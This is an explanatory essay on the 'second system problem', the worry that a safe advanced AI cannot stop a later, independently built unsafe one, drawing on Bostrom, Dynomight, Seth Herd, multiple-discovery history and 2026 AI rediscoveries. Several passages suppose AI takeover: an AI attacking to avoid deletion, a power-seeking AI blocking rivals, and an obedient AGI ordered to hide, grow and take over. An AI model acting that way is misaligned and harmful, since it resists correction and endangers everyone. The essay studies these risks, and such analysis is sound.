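# Independent rediscovery of advanced AI and the problem of a second, unsafe system

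## What the argument says

The second system problem is an objection to a common plan for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The plan is to learn how to build an advanced AI that harms nobody, and to build it before somebody builds a dangerous one. However, another developer may independently reach similar ability and build a system without the same restrictions. That system could then outcompete the safe AI or cause a catastrophe that the safe AI cannot prevent.

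In this debate, advanced AI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work, including designing better AI, at least as well as the best human experts. The frontier is the group of most capable systems at a given time. Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI to aim at what people intend. A safe system is one that does not cause catastrophic harm, either because alignment succeeded or because its makers limited what it can do.

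Safety in this sense is a property of a single system. Good brakes on one car don't protect pedestrians from other cars. Similarly, even if one developer solved alignment completely, the world could remain just as exposed to a second system, meaning an AI of similar capability that a different developer builds later, with no assurance that it is safe.

### The careful builder and the careless imitator

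In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight accepts two claims. The first is that superhuman AI would be dangerous by default, because it is hard to predict what something much smarter than humans would do, and because humans have set a poor example in how they treat less intelligent creatures. The second is that careful people can still build a version that is nice to them. People usually conclude that researchers should immediately work out how to do this, but Dynomight doubts that this is enough.

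The doubt takes the form of a short story. A smart, careful developer solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone. This AI also will not build another AI that could hurt anyone, or any AI whose descendants could. A second person sees how good it is and decides to make one too, but is sloppy and gets the safety part wrong. When this person switches the machine on, everyone dies. The story doesn't depend on theft or malice. The careful developer's guarantee covers the first AI and its descendants, but not the AIs that other people might build.

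Dynomight then looks for ways to block the sloppy developer. Governments could regulate AI, keep the research secret, restrict the hardware or watch everybody all the time. Any of these might work, but alignment research contributes little to them, and they may be harder than alignment. Limiting the damage that one AI can do also looks unpromising. People could in principle spread out to survive nuclear weapons. Dynomight puts the heavy-damage radius of the most powerful American warhead at 3 km, an area that would hold 1,213 people at the average population density of the continental United States. But a hostile AI, unlike a bomb, could adapt to precautions. If people split into isolated groups of five million to survive engineered viruses, it could make a virus that birds carry, or attack the ozone layer.

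Alignment research might still help by producing a guardian AI, a safe system built to stop dangerous ones. Dynomight worries that whatever keeps the guardian safe may also make it slower, less informed or less free to act, so that it loses to an AI without those restrictions. The guardian's owners then have three options. They can tell it to stop anyone else from building a new AI, by whatever means necessary, hope that being first gives it a lead that no other AI ever closes, or hope that making it safe doesn't make it less effective.

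Dynomight states this last hope in terms of sets, and it is worth writing out. Let *A* be all the AIs that anyone could build, *S* the safe ones among them, and *E* the effectiveness of a system. Because *S* is a part of *A*,

max *E* over *S* ≤ max *E* over *A*,

and the two sides are equal only if some safe system ties for the most effective AI possible. This settles the direction of the gap and says nothing about its size. It also compares the best systems that could exist, whereas a real contest is between whatever two developers have managed to build. A sloppy imitator may fall a long way short of the best AI in *A*.

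### A nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery

Dynomight's essay uses an analogy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

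Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the idea. If the government closed the physics departments, students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess right. Even if nothing ever leaked from the United States, scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently. Secrecy could only delay rediscovery, and Bostrom argues that even if civilization collapsed and forgot the method,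 people would find it again once they went back to nuclear physics.

The more general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias,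 *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, stresses that Bostrom never claims that the actual world is vulnerable.

In one variation, Bostrom supposes that five semi-skilled people need a year of work to make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, the task would be no easier, but Bostrom expects that civilization would be gone within a few years because only one group has to succeed.

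AI differs from the example in two ways, one that lowers the risk and one that raises it. Far fewer people could build it, because frontier AI takes money, specialists and large amounts of computing power, while glass and batteries are easy to get. But a homemade bomb is harmless until somebody wants to use it, whereas a builder of advanced AI only has to be careless if the technology is dangerous by default, as Dynomight assumes. Bostrom describes a similar case when he discusses accidents, where a cautious first actor helps little if a rush of incautious ones follows with the same risky technology. He mentions AI itself in a note, where competition forces a leading developer to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone who will take greater risks. This starting point is worse than Dynomight's because the first system may also be unsafe.

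### The premises

Neither author sets the argument out step by step. It rests on five claims:

1. Other developers can build an AI of similar capability without access to the first developer's methods. This is independent rediscovery.
2. They can do so soon, before the first developer has turned a lead into lasting protection.
3. At least one of their systems will be unsafe.
4. Safety restrictions make a system less effective. The loss, in performance, speed or money, is the safety cost; researchers often call it the alignment tax.
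5. An unsafe system of similar capability can do irreversible harm before anyone stops it.

The claim about irreversible harm is the boldest of the five, but it does not require an AI vastly more intelligent than people. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and could defeat them if the AIs acted together.

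People draw two conclusions from this list and often conflate them. In the contest version, the unsafe system overtakes the safe one and defeats it by taking its customers, its computing power or, eventually, its ability to resist. In the catastrophe version, the unsafe system does fatal damage without defeating the safe one.

The contest version needs all five premises, including a strong form of the one about timing. The second system must arrive while near-parity in capability is still possible, meaning that the two systems are close enough in ability and resources that neither can simply overpower the other. The disadvantage of being safe then gives the newcomer the edge. Without it, the safe system would have everything the newcomer has plus a head start, so the newcomer would need some other advantage, such as a richer owner. A first system that sought power for itself would be unlikely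 to let a second get this close. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several will shape the future, opens with the natural thought that a power-seeking AI which got ahead would keep others from catching up. A safe system may well lack the motive, or the permission, to do the same.

The catastrophe version depends almost entirely on rediscovery, an unsafe system and irreversible harm. It does not require parity, because the safe AI could be stronger in every respect and finish undefeated, with nobody left for it to serve. The safety cost is not essential either, although a slow and restricted defender would make things worse. Timing still matters if defences are on the way, because the dangerous system then has to appear before they do. Bostrom allows that for some technologies no protection may be possible, in which case the world stays vulnerable permanently and a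 second system that comes fifty years late is as deadly as one that comes next month.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) suggests several reasons why an AI might attack even if it is unlikely to win. An AI that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may want something short of world domination, or it may overestimate its own strength. Such attacks would often fail, so the catastrophe version of the argument has to assume that at least one succeeds.

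Dynomight's essay contains both the catastrophe and the contest versions of the argument without marking the change. The story of the sloppy imitator is the catastrophe version, since the two AIs never meet, while the guardian passage is about a fight between them. Of the three ways out, only stopping everyone else deals with both versions. A permanent lead, or safety measures that put an AI at no disadvantage, would resolve the contest version, but an unsafe AI that is years behind and slightly worse could still release a pathogen.

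Giving up a premise also makes an argument more probable. If each of the five premises were 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be 0.8^5, or 33%. Without the premise about the safety cost, it would be 41%. These percentages are made up, but they show how someone could find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion is probably false.

### Many developers, each with a small chance of failure

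The third premise, that at least one system will be unsafe, gets most of its force from repetition. Suppose that each of *n* developers builds a system with a probability *p* of being unsafe, and that one developer's failure has no bearing on another's. All the systems are safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one unsafe system is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of building an unsafe system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If each developer's risk falls to 1%, the total is still about 18%. To keep the total under 10%, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.5%. Bostrom notes more generally that when many actors can each take a step on their own, the probability that at least one takes it tends to one as the number of actors grows.

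| Developers | Independent, 1% each | Independent, 5% each | One shared method, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 5% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 5% |

The last column shows what happens when developers share methods. It assumes the extreme case, in which all developers use the same safety technique, which is either sound for all of them (95%) or flawed for all of them (5%). Twenty developers still produce an average of one unsafe system, but now either all their systems are unsafe or none are. The chance of at least one unsafe system therefore stays at 5% however many developers there are.

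The effect is even stronger if the first system is already known to be safe, as the argument assumes. If all twenty developers use the same technique, that one success proves the technique sound, and the risk from the others falls to zero. If each develops a technique independently, the first success is no evidence about the other nineteen systems, and the chance that at least one of them is unsafe is 62%. Reality presumably lies in between. If fifteen developers share a technique and the other five each use their own, there are six independent trials, and the chance of at least one unsafe system is 26%. The risk depends more on how many different approaches to safety are in use than on how many developers there are.

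This is good news only if developers who gain the capability also gain the safety technique. A developer who reaches the frontier independently lacks the first developer's safety methods unless the first developer publishes them. Even then, the newcomer has to apply them properly, which Dynomight's imitator fails to do.

The formula also leaves out differences between developers. If nineteen developers each run a 0.5% risk of producing an unsafe system and a twentieth runs a 50% risk, the average is about 3%. If all twenty ran that average risk, the chance of at least one unsafe system would be roughly 45%. With the actual risks it is 55%, nearly all of it due to the one careless developer. Making the other nineteen more careful would hardly change the result.

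An unsafe system also does not necessarily cause a disaster. If only one unsafe system in ten does irreversible harm, the 64% figure for twenty independent developers falls to just under a 10% chance of such harm. Treating the 64% as the probability of catastrophe leaves out the fifth premise.

### Many owners of obedient AIs

The danger described so far is a technical failure, in which somebody builds an AI that does not do what its builder wanted. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd supposes that no such failure happens and reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons.

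Herd expects developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human ability across the board, that follows its owner's orders. An obedient AI is probably easier to build than one that acts on the values of humanity as a whole, and it suits people who like power. If progress is fairly gradual, the first AGI could stop its rivals only by sabotaging them through hacking and then monitoring the world for new ones. That might fail or set off a nuclear war, and its owners may not dare to try. So more and more people come to own an AGI that can improve itself, until one of them orders it to hide, grow and take over. Such an AI could set up self-replicating factories, underground or away from Earth if necessary, and use them to raise its own intelligence until it has an attack that works. Herd thinks that whoever goes first will probably win.

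Herd calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no second round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody did. The label fits an owner who wants to rule the world. It fits less well for an owner who would be content with peace, whose only reason to strike is fear that someone else will. That case is closer to Bostrom's "safe first strike", an imagined world in which nuclear weapons cannot survive a surprise attack and mutual fear alone could start a war. Bostrom remarks that this would be much less alarming between countries with relations like those between Finland and Sweden. Herd answers that not all owners resemble Finland and Sweden, and that the worst of them tends to move first because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction.

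This mechanism changes what "unsafe" has to mean in the third premise. Every AI in Herd's scenario is aligned with its owner, and the harm comes from an owner's order. Shared alignment methods therefore no longer reduce the risk as they did in the calculation above, because sharing a technique does not give other developers good intentions.

A reader replied to Herd that the scenario contradicts itself, because a first owner who could win by attacking first could also stop all the others. Herd agreed that the same capabilities serve both purposes. The remaining point was that a decent owner might put off a bloody and risky intervention until a worse owner made one. Another reader saw no reason why rapid growth should help attackers more than defenders. Herd suspects that physics favours attack but conceded that the true balance is unknown.

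Two days after publishing, Herd corrected the post. Herd now thought the outcome was so obviously bad that the first groups to control AGI would probably foresee it and try to stop further AGIs before they spread, even at considerable risk. Herd also thought that people could survive with a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. The risk of an attack grows with both the number of owners and the length of time. If nine owners, as many as there are states with nuclear weapons, each had an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 9% in the first year and 60% over ten years.

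With the correction, Dynomight's first way out, stopping everyone else, becomes a prediction of what the first owners of AGI will do. Herd hopes for a mild form of this, in which they declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely enough that other governments accept it. The danger then comes earlier than in the original post, when a few people with the first such systems decide how far to go to stop anyone else from having one.

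## Independent rediscovery in science and in AI

The belief that advanced AI will be independently rediscovered is based largely on history, in which people have often reached the same result without access to each other's methods. AI labs have added several examples in 2026, although some look less independent when examined closely.

### Ways of arriving second

In the purest case of independent rediscovery, the later developer doesn't know that anybody has succeeded. More often, the developer knows that the technology exists but not how it works. Developers can instead copy published work, steal unpublished work or, in AI, use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Theft and distillation require some access to the first developer or its product, so better security might prevent them, but it can't stop somebody from working out the answer alone.

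Knowing that something can be done makes it much easier to do, partly because it removes the risk of spending years on something impossible. Suppose a project costs $1 billion, has a 10% chance of working, and would bring in $5 billion if it works. On average it brings in $500 million, half its cost, so a sensible company doesn't fund it. Once a rival shows that the idea works, the same project brings in five times its cost.

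A demonstration may also show where to look. If exactly one of ten approaches works and each takes a year to test, a team that tries them in random order needs 5.5 years on average. A clue that eliminates five of the wrong approaches cuts the average to three years.

Werner Heisenberg, a physicist on Germany's wartime uranium project, was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Hidden microphones recorded him and his colleagues. That night he said a bomb would need about a tonne of uranium-235. Eight days later he gave the other prisoners a lecture with a roughly correct theory and a far smaller figure. Historians still argue about how much he had worked out during the war, but the news certainly prompted him to work on the calculation.

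Secrecy can reveal the same clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### Counts of multiple discovery

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, collected from histories of science and technology, that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions depend on the existing culture as well as on talent, so once the necessary parts exist, somebody will probably put them together.

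The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four or more. Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern and single discoveries were what needed explaining. Many had only one discoverer because everybody else stopped when the first result came out. Even exceptional talent didn't make a scientist irreplaceable. Merton counted at least 32 discoveries by Lord Kelvin that other people also made.

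Merton's cases were less simultaneous than the famous examples suggest. About a fifth fell within a single year, but in about a third the discoveries were ten or more years apart. This pattern gives only mild reason to worry that a second developer will arrive soon.

Critics have objected that these lists match discoveries too loosely. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas often treated a whole class of inventions as one invention. The historian Thomas Kuhn had made a similar point in 1959 about the conservation of energy, a standard example of multiple discovery. He counted twelve people who grasped essential parts of the idea between 1830 and 1850, but found that they had mostly discovered different pieces of it. Those pieces look like one discovery only to people who already know the finished theory.

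This matters less for AI than for the history of ideas. A second developer only has to build a system that can do similar things to the first, and two quite different designs may both be able to make a virus.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Histories of science record famous discoveries, and a priority dispute makes a discovery more famous. The lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they cannot directly show how common multiples are.

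Michaël Bikard addressed part of this problem in *Idea Twins* (2020). He searched for papers that appeared at about the same time and that later scientists often cited together, as if for a single finding. This method relies on many working scientists' judgement instead of a historian's and finds obscure cases, but it still misses cases where one team didn't publish.

Patent lawsuits provide a different sample. A company can infringe a patent without having heard of it, so plaintiffs don't need to show copying. Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley, in *Copying in Patent Law* (2009), found that about one complaint in nine alleged copying, and that courts found it in under 2% of cases. Most defendants had apparently developed their products themselves. But lawsuits are a skewed sample as well, since deliberate copiers may avoid them by paying for a licence or designing around the patent.

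### The chance of a second discoverer

In 1963, the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model in which a thousand blindfolded men each reach for an apple in a tree that holds a thousand. On average, about 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more.

This is an example of the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many separate chances, each of them small. If a discovery is made μ times on average, the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is

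P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

Given that there is at least one discoverer, the probability of at least two is

1 − μ / (e^μ − 1).

When the expected number of discoverers, μ, is 1, as in the apple example, this probability is 42%. It is 69% when μ is 2, 97% when μ is 5, and only 5% when μ is 0.1.

Price's model predicts 184 discoveries with two independent discoverers, 61 with three, 15 with four and 3 with five. Merton counted 179, 51, 17 and 6, which is surprisingly close for such a crude model. But he also counted 11 with six or more, where the model predicts fewer than one. Some discoveries are evidently much easier to make than others, or attract many more people.

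The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the model on a larger collection in 1979. Of his 579 multiples, 449 had two discoverers, 104 had three and 18 had four. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.82 predicts about 432, 118 and 24. Contrary to Merton, Simonton concluded that if that mean is right, about 44% of possible discoveries had no discoverer in the period, 36% had one and only 20% had more. The chance of a second discoverer, given a first, would be about 35%.

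The 35% figure does not apply to advanced AI, because it describes a world in which people publish and publication stops others from finishing the same work. A physicist gains little by discovering something already in the journals, but a company gains a great deal by building a product that a rival already sells, so the rival's success encourages it to continue. Several of the world's richest companies are also working on AI at once, so it is probably among the discoveries with a high μ.

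The formula also leaves out time. Suppose all the other developers together would make a given discovery about once every four years. After the first discovery, the chance that another follows within a year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. It reaches 63% after four years and 92% after ten. A developer who needs a few months to put protections in place is therefore much more likely to finish before the second discovery than one who needs a decade.

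### Bombs and codes

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for dangerous rediscovery. The United States tested its first fission bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the Soviets detailed information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and their first bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. This espionage makes the Soviet bomb a poor example of independent work. But Soviet scientists also had a design of their own, tested in 1951, that weighed about half as much as the first and was about twice as powerful. They could evidently have built a bomb without Fuchs, though perhaps a year or two later.

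The hydrogen bomb is a better example. Its central idea, radiation implosion, is to use X-rays from a fission explosion to compress a separate container of fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked it out in early 1951, and four other countries later found it too.

| Country | First fission test | First full-scale test of radiation implosion | Time after the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | – |
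| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 14½ years |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | almost 16 years |

Britain had arrested Fuchs a year before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough, so he could not have passed it on, although he had given earlier American ideas to the Soviet Union. France had some help. The French weapons scientist Pierre Billaud later wrote that a British hint in 1967 had confirmed which French proposal was right. All four countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, because the Americans had exploded one.

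The length of a lag also depends on what counts as the same discovery, which can be hard to decide. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion but did not use radiation implosion. If it counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet lag shrinks from three years to nine months.

China started last and went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while the United States took more than seven years. The date a country finished depended heavily on when it started and how badly it wanted the weapon.

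Public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key, is the clearest of the three cases. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method essentially like Williamson's in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one essentially like Cocks's in 1977. The academics reached the two methods in the opposite order, which suggests that nothing had leaked. They also had no public demonstration that it could be done. Total secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of two to three and a half years.

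Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) tabulates several technology races. The gap between the first and second country was four years for the fission bomb, five years for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, under four months for satellites, and three weeks for human spaceflight. The last gap was so short because both superpowers had already been building rockets for over a decade when Yuri Gagarin flew, and they happened to finish at nearly the same time. China, which was not in that race, sent its first astronaut into space 42 years after Gagarin.

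### Near-simultaneous results from AI

In July 2026 two groups that didn't know about each other solved the same problem in quantum cryptography on the same day. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which aims to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that are both readable once the key is revealed. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted their proof at 10:35 a.m. on 23 July, and Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted his three hours and eighteen minutes later.

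However, they had two important things in common. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same question at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month. Each then gave it to the same new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which both papers credit with the core ideas. Ragavan redirected the model every two hours, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system that helps models propose and criticise solutions.

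The two discoveries came close together because both teams started after the talk and finished within the month. But it is hard to call them independent, since both teams seem to have got the answer largely from the same new model. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, so the model probably made the difference for him.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether this was possible under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had started only a week earlier. Its researchers had heard a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical challenges, had been solved. OpenAI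 then set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the others, at a cost of millions of dollars. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems. Quanta Magazine notes that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released. The company also told reporters that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

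Whoever is right about the method, a rumour about what another company's AI could do was enough to prompt the search, so the decision to look was not independent. The search finished within a week. This should worry anyone who hopes to keep an AI breakthrough secret, because rumours of success are hard to contain even when the details don't leak.

### Two proofs on 23 November

OpenAI and Anthropic produced a closer match in November. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications. Mathematicians write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the formulas that are easy to compute in this way and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Quanta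 Magazine's *Transformation* explains that many experts saw it as a step towards the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Both companies proved the conjecture and published on 23 November, Anthropic first. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that for an *n* × *n* matrix the number of steps grows at least as fast as

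exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since any polynomial *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), an exponent above 1 on the logarithm is enough to outgrow every polynomial. Both results therefore settle the conjecture, and Anthropic's is somewhat stronger.

Anthropic's paper appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes before OpenAI's, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report that compares when the files went online. A Dutch article, WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026), puts the gap at over five hours. OpenAI could hardly have copied Anthropic's proof in either interval, because its own paper came with 440,000 lines of computer-checkable code. If it had copied the proof, it would presumably have taken Anthropic's stronger result.

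The proofs still had a lot in common. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, with a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization, a standard method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. WATTBA reports that OpenAI's manuscript credits one of its methods to a result that Anthropic's model Claude had produced in October. Anthropic's paper, in turn, cites an OpenAI manuscript. OpenAI had also published new lower bounds for the permanent, among the ten results thezvi covers in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The two labs seem to have read each other's earlier work and then finished their proofs separately.

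The publication times also don't show when the labs found their proofs. OpenAI's change log dates its result to 6 November, though 凤凰网 points out that the company offered no evidence for this. If the date is right, OpenAI held a finished result for 17 days before releasing it within hours of its competitor's. Neither company has said how long its model worked on the problem. The discoveries may have been a day apart or several weeks apart.

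A lab that has a result ready will publish as soon as a rival does, so short publication gaps are weak evidence of short discovery gaps. Long publication gaps can also mislead. GCHQ made its discovery before the academics did, but revealed it 20 years after they published.

A month earlier, on 26 October, the same two companies had announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held, roughly, that a standard logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst cases. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) notes that both companies spoke to the magazine *Science* about it. The shared date and magazine suggest that the announcements were arranged.

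### Weaknesses that nobody has published

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a discovery with more obvious dangers. Anthropic (2026) writes that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

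Outsiders have some confirmation that the discovery is real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

They have much less evidence about its independence. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they do not name the algorithms. It isn't even clear from the statement whether both found the same weaknesses. The word "separately" rules out a joint project, but a rumour like the one that prompted the work on Navier–Stokes could still have played a part.

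Even so, this is the example from 2026 that most resembles the second system problem. Both companies had strong reasons to keep quiet, and a second lab still found weaknesses of its own. The companies expect others to follow. They warn that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument also justifies the companies' own research, but it is hard to see why a third lab could never do what these two did.

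### Results and the models that produce them

These are all rediscoveries made *with* AI. The second system problem is about rediscovering how to build the AI, which is much harder. Once a capable model exists, a single student may be able to repeat one of its results in a few days, but building the model takes large amounts of computing power, data and engineering. A mathematical problem also has a precise statement and a proof that a computer can check, whereas nobody can write down in advance exactly what a superhuman AI is and then search for it.

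The two kinds of rediscovery call for different precautions. If everybody depends on the same model, as the two teams in July did, its owner can refuse to help with dangerous requests. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such refusals don't affect a developer with an equally capable model of its own.

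The November results are still indirect evidence about building AI. Two companies each had a model that could prove VP ≠ VNP, so by late November both had whatever ability the proof required. But neither company started from scratch. Modern language models are based on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Competing labs also read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire each other's staff, and much of what they have in common is copied from published work.

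Reasoning models are a more direct example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through problems step by step before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. It kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published a training method based on rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

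DeepSeek's work was not strictly independent rediscovery, because DeepSeek knew that the idea worked and roughly where to look. OpenAI also suspected it of distillation. But the work took only four months, and a careless developer of advanced AI would probably have the same kind of help.

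## How far behind the leading developers the others are

Researchers have measured many lags like DeepSeek's four months with R1, mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by roughly two to ten months, depending on the test and the method. The leading US labs were much closer to one another.

### Measuring a lag

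A follower's lag can be measured by counting the days between its model's release and the first day on which a leading model had scored at least as well on the same test. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights (the trained parameters) of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier.

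By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A follower falls another day behind every day until it releases something better. If it is *L* days behind at each release and releases a model every *T* days, its average lag is

*L* + *T*/2.

A developer that releases a model every 90 days and is 90 days behind at each release is 135 days behind on average, because its lag grows between releases. For this reason alone, lags averaged over time are longer than lags measured at release.

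The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and counting from then gives a lag of 52 days. The earlier date is more useful for the second system problem, because a developer can use its own model before anyone else can download it.

The frontier also rises in jumps, which makes any single estimate of the lag unreliable. Suppose the best leading model scores 100 from January and 120 from June. A follower that scores 100 in August is seven months behind, because a leader first reached 100 in January. A follower that scores 101 in August is only two months behind, because no leader reached 101 until June. The one-point difference, which is probably less than the test's margin of error, shortens the lag by five months.

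### Open-weight and Chinese models

The research institute Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result for cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests and published them in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

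| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Major open-weight models at release, 2024–2026 | about 2–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, average for January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, average for January – May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model behind best US model, since 2023 | average 7 months, range 4–14 |
| AISI | Open-weight models on cyber tests, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
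| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on cyber tests, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catching up. For its four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last day on which the frontier was not significantly better. This rule is generous, because an open-weight model can count as caught up even if it beats the older leader in only 5% of the simulated samples that Epoch AI uses to estimate uncertainty. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

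The gap looks even larger when measured in points. It averaged 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Jumps in the frontier probably explain some of the difference between the two measures, since a follower that narrowly beats GPT-5 is treated as matching the frontier up to the next record.

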